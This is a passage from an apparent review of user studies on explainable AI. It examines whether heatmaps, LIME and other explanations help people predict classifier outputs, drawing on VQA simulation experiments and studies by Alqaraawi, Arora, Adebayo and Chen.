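Users might ignore explanations and study the outputs instead, or they might read the explanations and learn nothing they hadn't already learned from the outputs. Improving an explanation is pointless if nobody reads it, but an explanation that is redundant for these users could still help someone who has seen few outputs, such as a loan applicant who knows of only one decision.

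Third, people may read the explanations but can't get anything useful from them, for any of the reasons in earlier sections. The table shows the result to expect under each account.

| Experiment | Users ignore explanations | Explanations repeat what outputs teach | Users read explanations but can't use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with a wrong one | No change | Predictions may change | Predictions may change |
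| Give explanations to people who have seen no outputs | No gain | Gain | No gain |
| Give explanations to people who have seen outputs | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Most simulation studies run only the last of these experiments, where all three accounts predict the same result.

### Predicting a program that answers questions about photographs

The last two experiments in the table come from *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018). They used a program that takes a photograph and a question, such as "What room is this?", and picks one of 1,000 stored answers. Its answers follow patterns that people can learn. For example, when asked about the colour of a small object, it may name the most prominent colour in the picture, and it answers even if the object isn't there.

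The researchers recruited 280 people online for two tasks. In failure prediction, people judged whether the program would answer correctly. In answer prediction, a forward simulation task, they picked the program's exact answer from its 1,000 possible answers. Each person was given one question about 100 photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test. For answer prediction, the researchers chose the photographs at random, so many of the questions made no sense, such as one asking the colour of an umbrella in a picture without one.

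Some people received feedback after each training photograph. In failure prediction they learned whether the program had been right, and in answer prediction they learned what it had answered. Nobody received feedback during the test.

| | Failure prediction | Answer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common response | 58.29% ("correct") | 13.4% ("no") |
| Always giving the program's most common answer to that question | | 31.43% |
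| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback raised accuracy by 13 points in failure prediction and 30 points in answer prediction. Only the larger rise came from seeing the program's answers. About ten of those 30 points could come from learning the program's most common answer to the question, but the rest required people to connect its answers with what was in the photographs. People learned that the program answers "What time is it?" with words such as "daytime" instead of clock times, and that it counts badly, so its answers to "How many people are there?" are based on the general layout of the scene.

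The researchers then tested three kinds of explanation. One was a bar chart of the program's confidence in its five likeliest answers, without the answers themselves. Another was a heatmap of the parts of the photograph and the words of the question that the program weighted most heavily. The third was a Grad-CAM heatmap. They tried each in three arrangements:

- with feedback, and with explanations in both training and test;
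- with feedback, and with explanations in training only;
- without feedback, and with explanations in the test only.

None of these explanations made a statistically significant difference compared with the same feedback condition without explanations. An earlier version of the paper, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), reports that people were slightly worse at predicting answers when given explanations.

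The last arrangement is the most informative because people had seen none of the program's outputs. If explanations failed only because they repeated what people could learn from outputs, they should have helped here. But without feedback, people also couldn't learn what a heatmap meant, such as whether a tightly focused one goes with right answers. People may need outputs to make sense of an explanation, and if so, a group without outputs isn't a fair test of whether explanations only repeat what outputs show.

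The experiment was also too small to rule out modest gains. The earlier version describes two people per question in each explanation condition, which over seven questions makes 14 people and 700 test answers per condition. If all those answers were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 5 points. The actual margin must be larger because so few people gave the answers. A gain of 6 points, the average in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, could have gone unnoticed.

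Some of the explanations also contained little information about when the model would fail. The researchers trained programs to predict the failures. One that was given the model's confidence in its top five answers, which people saw as a bar chart, was right 61.43% of the time. That is barely better than always guessing "correct", so studying the chart more closely would not have helped people much. A program given the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap reached 73.14%, so the heatmaps did contain some information about failures. People who had 50 rounds of feedback and no heatmap did slightly better. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare the abilities of people and programs, and the programs had learned from many different questions while each person had only one.

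Whether people see outputs one at a time or in sets also affects how well they learn to predict them. In the earlier version, one group trained on sets of 4 to 16 photographs for which the program had given the same answer. This made the pattern easier to spot, and they guessed the answer 68.7% of the time in training, compared with 49.3% for people who trained on single photographs. But when tested on single photographs, the people who had trained on sets scored 41.6%, about 10 points below the other group. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that looking for what a set had in common distracted people from the details of individual pictures.

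Hase and Bansal's users had less opportunity to learn from outputs than people in the photograph experiment. In the forward test, they studied 16 cases before predicting and never practised with feedback. The 30-point benefit from outputs in the photograph experiment therefore doesn't imply a similar benefit for Hase and Bansal's users.

### Evidence that people read explanations

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested the effects of heatmaps and of the network's numerical scores separately. Their 64 technically trained participants predicted whether an image network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar examples and whether the network had detected the animal in them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of the examples, and half saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest scores. Participants saw no heatmaps of the 14 test photographs,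 since those could have revealed the answers.

People who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those who didn't (p = .045). The difference is less than one photograph out of 14, and a 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from almost zero to about 11 points. The scores gave people more detail about the outputs but made no significant difference (p = .169), which is a small reason to doubt that more output information always helps.

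Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. Among people who saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a heatmap could mark, such as a horse's legs or outline. Among people who didn't see heatmaps, the share was 54.6%, and they more often mentioned the background or the colours. So the heatmaps changed what people thought about the network, even though their predictions improved only a little.

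Arora and colleagues found similar evidence in how people edited hotel reviews. The table gives the share of first edits that fell on the 20% of words highlighted most strongly. If people had picked words at random, this share would have been about 20%.

| Highlights | First deletion | First substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model's own weights | 48.5% | 43.0% |
| LIME | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1% | 50.8% |
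| Surrogate's weights | 42.5% | 47.1% |

People followed LIME's highlights most often, so they were evidently paying attention, but LIME didn't help them lower the model's confidence even while the highlights were on the screen. The 20% benchmark exaggerates the effect somewhat, because nobody edits words at random. Someone without highlights would also be more likely to replace "husband" than "the", and the published figures don't show how often people without explanations edited the same words. The figures also cover only the editing. Participants guessed each label before the highlights appeared, so the figures don't show whether people used what they remembered from earlier highlights when guessing.

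Experiments with wrong explanations also suggest that people don't ignore explanations. Baer and colleagues' participants did much worse when the highlighting was in the wrong place, so at least some of them must have looked at it. On two of Colin and colleagues' three tasks, participants did worse on average with a map unrelated to the classifier than with no map.

The best evidence that people prefer outputs to explanations comes from a different task. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and heatmaps, rated from 1 to 5 whether the company should sell the model, and gave their reasons.

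When the researchers trained a model on partly mislabelled pictures, people gave it a median rating of 1 or 2, depending on the heatmap method, and most cited the wrong labels as their reason. They also rejected a model whose top layer the researchers had reset, again because of its labels. Another model had learned to recognise the background instead of the animal. Most people said its heatmap did not highlight what they expected, but they rejected this model less firmly, with median ratings of 2 or 3.

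People therefore seem to have used whichever evidence showed the fault most clearly. A wrong breed name is easier to notice than a highlighted background, which needs interpretation. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may rely on labels only when the subject is familiar, as dogs are. Someone who can't tell whether a label is wrong would have to judge the model another way. The study doesn't show what people use when they have to predict an output they can't see.

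### What people already expect

When a classifier behaves as a sensible person would, people who know the subject can predict its output without an explanation. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, someone who always predicts the true label will already match its output 90% of the time, so an explanation can improve their score by at most 10 percentage points. Hase and Bansal's balanced forward test removed this limit.

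Expecting a classifier to be right can make its outputs harder to predict on a test that balances correct and incorrect ones. Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. They correctly predicted its output in 79.4% of cases where it detected an animal that was there, compared with 36.7% where it missed an animal and 46.9% where it detected one that wasn't there. The researchers caution against drawing firm conclusions from this comparison because they hadn't fully balanced the order of the photographs and included none where the network correctly detected nothing.

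*It Takes Two to Tango* found the same optimism in people who had no experience with the program. They expected it to answer correctly 75.46% of the time, but it did so 61.52% of the time. They were especially confident about counting, which such programs did badly. According to *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, people are optimistic because, without specific information about an AI, they assume it will decide as they would. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) calls this "belief projection". One sign of it is that people predict an AI better when it is right than when it is wrong.

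*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* also gives a formula for how a heatmap changes that first guess:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is how strongly people expect category $c$ from the picture $x$ alone. The term $p(e \mid c, x)$ measures how closely the heatmap $e$ resembles the areas people would mark themselves to justify that category. Suppose people are 70% sure that the AI will output "toaster" and 30% sure that it will output "quill". If the heatmap fits "quill" five times as well, the new probability of "quill" is

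$$\frac{5 \times 0.3}{5 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.7} = 0.68$$

The researchers tested the formula on 89 photographs, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. One group predicted the AI's output without seeing heatmaps, and their predictions supplied the first guesses. Others marked the areas they thought important for each category. The formula's results correlated strongly (0.86) with the predictions of people who saw heatmaps. If those people had ignored the heatmaps, their predictions would have stayed close to the first guesses.

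A person can read an explanation carefully and rightly keep their first guess. In the formula, this happens when a heatmap fits both categories equally well, because the two likelihoods cancel. For example, the heatmap might highlight an ear that could belong to a red fox or a kit fox. An experimenter who looked only at the predictions might wrongly conclude that the person had ignored the heatmap.

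Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) ask in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* what explanations can achieve for people who lack such expectations. They distinguish emulation tasks, such as recognising objects, where people know the right answer and the model imitates them, from discovery tasks, such as detecting fake reviews, where people don't know it. They prove that an explanation can help even someone with no knowledge of the subject better predict a model's output, provided that the person reasons perfectly from the information available.

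Their example is an alien who understands no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with the category "sports", but not whether the model is right to do so. Once people have seen the model's output, an explanation derived only from the model can't help them judge whether that output is correct unless they know something about the subject.

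If prior knowledge were the main reason that explanations add little, they should help more in discovery tasks. The evidence is mixed. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, LIME helped more with incomes than with film reviews, though the difference was uncertain. But no explanation significantly improved people's guesses about the fake-review models, even though prior knowledge was of little use there.

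Chen and colleagues measured how much weight people give to their own expectations in an experiment with 242 participants. Participants used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers also showed them an invented prediction and highlighted the feature that had supposedly mattered more, which was invented too. One group saw the features' real names, while for the other group they were called "feature A" and "feature B". People agreed with the prediction 54.32% of the time when they knew the names and 70.64% when they didn't.

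The next table covers the 70 people who knew the names and believed that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more. Each case was either a highly educated young person or an older person with little education.

| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | Education | 90.71% |
| As expected | Age | 83.57% |
| Opposite to expected | Education | 22.14% |
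| Opposite to expected | Age | 25.00% |

When education was highlighted, changing the prediction lowered agreement by 69 points. When the prediction was the expected one, changing the highlight lowered agreement by 7 points, which was still a significant effect (p = .017). People read the explanation, but their own beliefs about income affected their agreement far more. Participants could see the model's supposed output and only had to decide whether to accept it, so this was not a simulation test. It does show that a highlight may do little to change the mind of someone who already has an opinion.

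### How much the outputs leave to learn

In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the groups without explanations guessed the labels only slightly better than chance, even though participants saw the model's output for about 225 different texts (30 reviews, each edited about 7.5 times on average). If the explanations were redundant because people had already learned their content from the outputs, these groups should have predicted well.

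Most of the 225 outputs were for slightly different versions of the same 30 reviews, so someone would learn more from them about the effect of a word in one review than about how the model labels a new one. A person who deletes a word and watches the model's confidence change is doing by hand roughly what LIME does, which may be why LIME's highlights didn't improve the editing. But while the highlights were visible, integrated gradients raised the share of labels people flipped by 8.8 percentage points, even though everyone could experiment in the same way.

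Explanations are more plausibly redundant where people already predict well without them. On Geng and colleagues' photographs of otters and beavers, people without explanations scored 92.2% in the final round, so even a perfect explanation could have added only about 8 points. In most of the experiments with small gains, including Hase and Bansal's, people had much more room to improve.

Sixt and colleagues' study of invented animals shows how much people can learn from well-arranged outputs. People did about as well overall with a sorted grid of just 50 pictures as with counterfactual pictures. The grid's five columns ran from pictures the network classified very confidently as one animal to those it classified very confidently as the other. But the task was to identify the features the network used, so the result doesn't establish that such a grid would help people predict its output.

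The researchers had also designed the animals so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and had checked in a preliminary study that the grid did not make every pattern obvious. Only 49% of the people in that study noticed that colour mattered. Many people expected a relevant colour to appear in only one column, so they dismissed colour when they saw blue animals of both kinds. Others correctly reasoned that one kind was just more likely to be blue. In the main study, counterfactual pictures helped most with colour, where the outputs followed a tendency with many exceptions.

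Another experiment found that adding explanations to outputs helped people judge a program's strengths. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), people watched two programs answer questions about pictures. Everyone saw each program's top five answers with their probabilities, and some people also saw a heatmap before the answers appeared. After every four questions, participants ranked how well the program had handled questions about actions, attributes, objects and numbers. By the end, the rankings of people who saw heatmaps correlated more strongly with the program's true strengths, at 0.81 against 0.76 for one program and 0.92 against 0.61 for the other.

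Only the second difference was statistically significant, and each group had just ten people. The groups with heatmaps also had to rate how helpful each one was, which may have made them think harder about the program. Ranking four types of question is much easier than predicting individual outputs. Still, people who had seen 100 of a program's answers apparently had more to learn about it.

In most of these studies everyone saw the outputs, so the idea that outputs make explanations redundant is still an inference. A direct test would compare four groups, who would see few or many outputs, with or without explanations. All four would first practise reading the same kind of explanation on a different classifier. If outputs replace explanations, the gain from explanations should be smaller for people who see many outputs. The test would need roughly 10,000 answers in total, if the answers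 are independent, because detecting a 5-point change in the gain takes about four times as many answers as detecting a 5-point gain.
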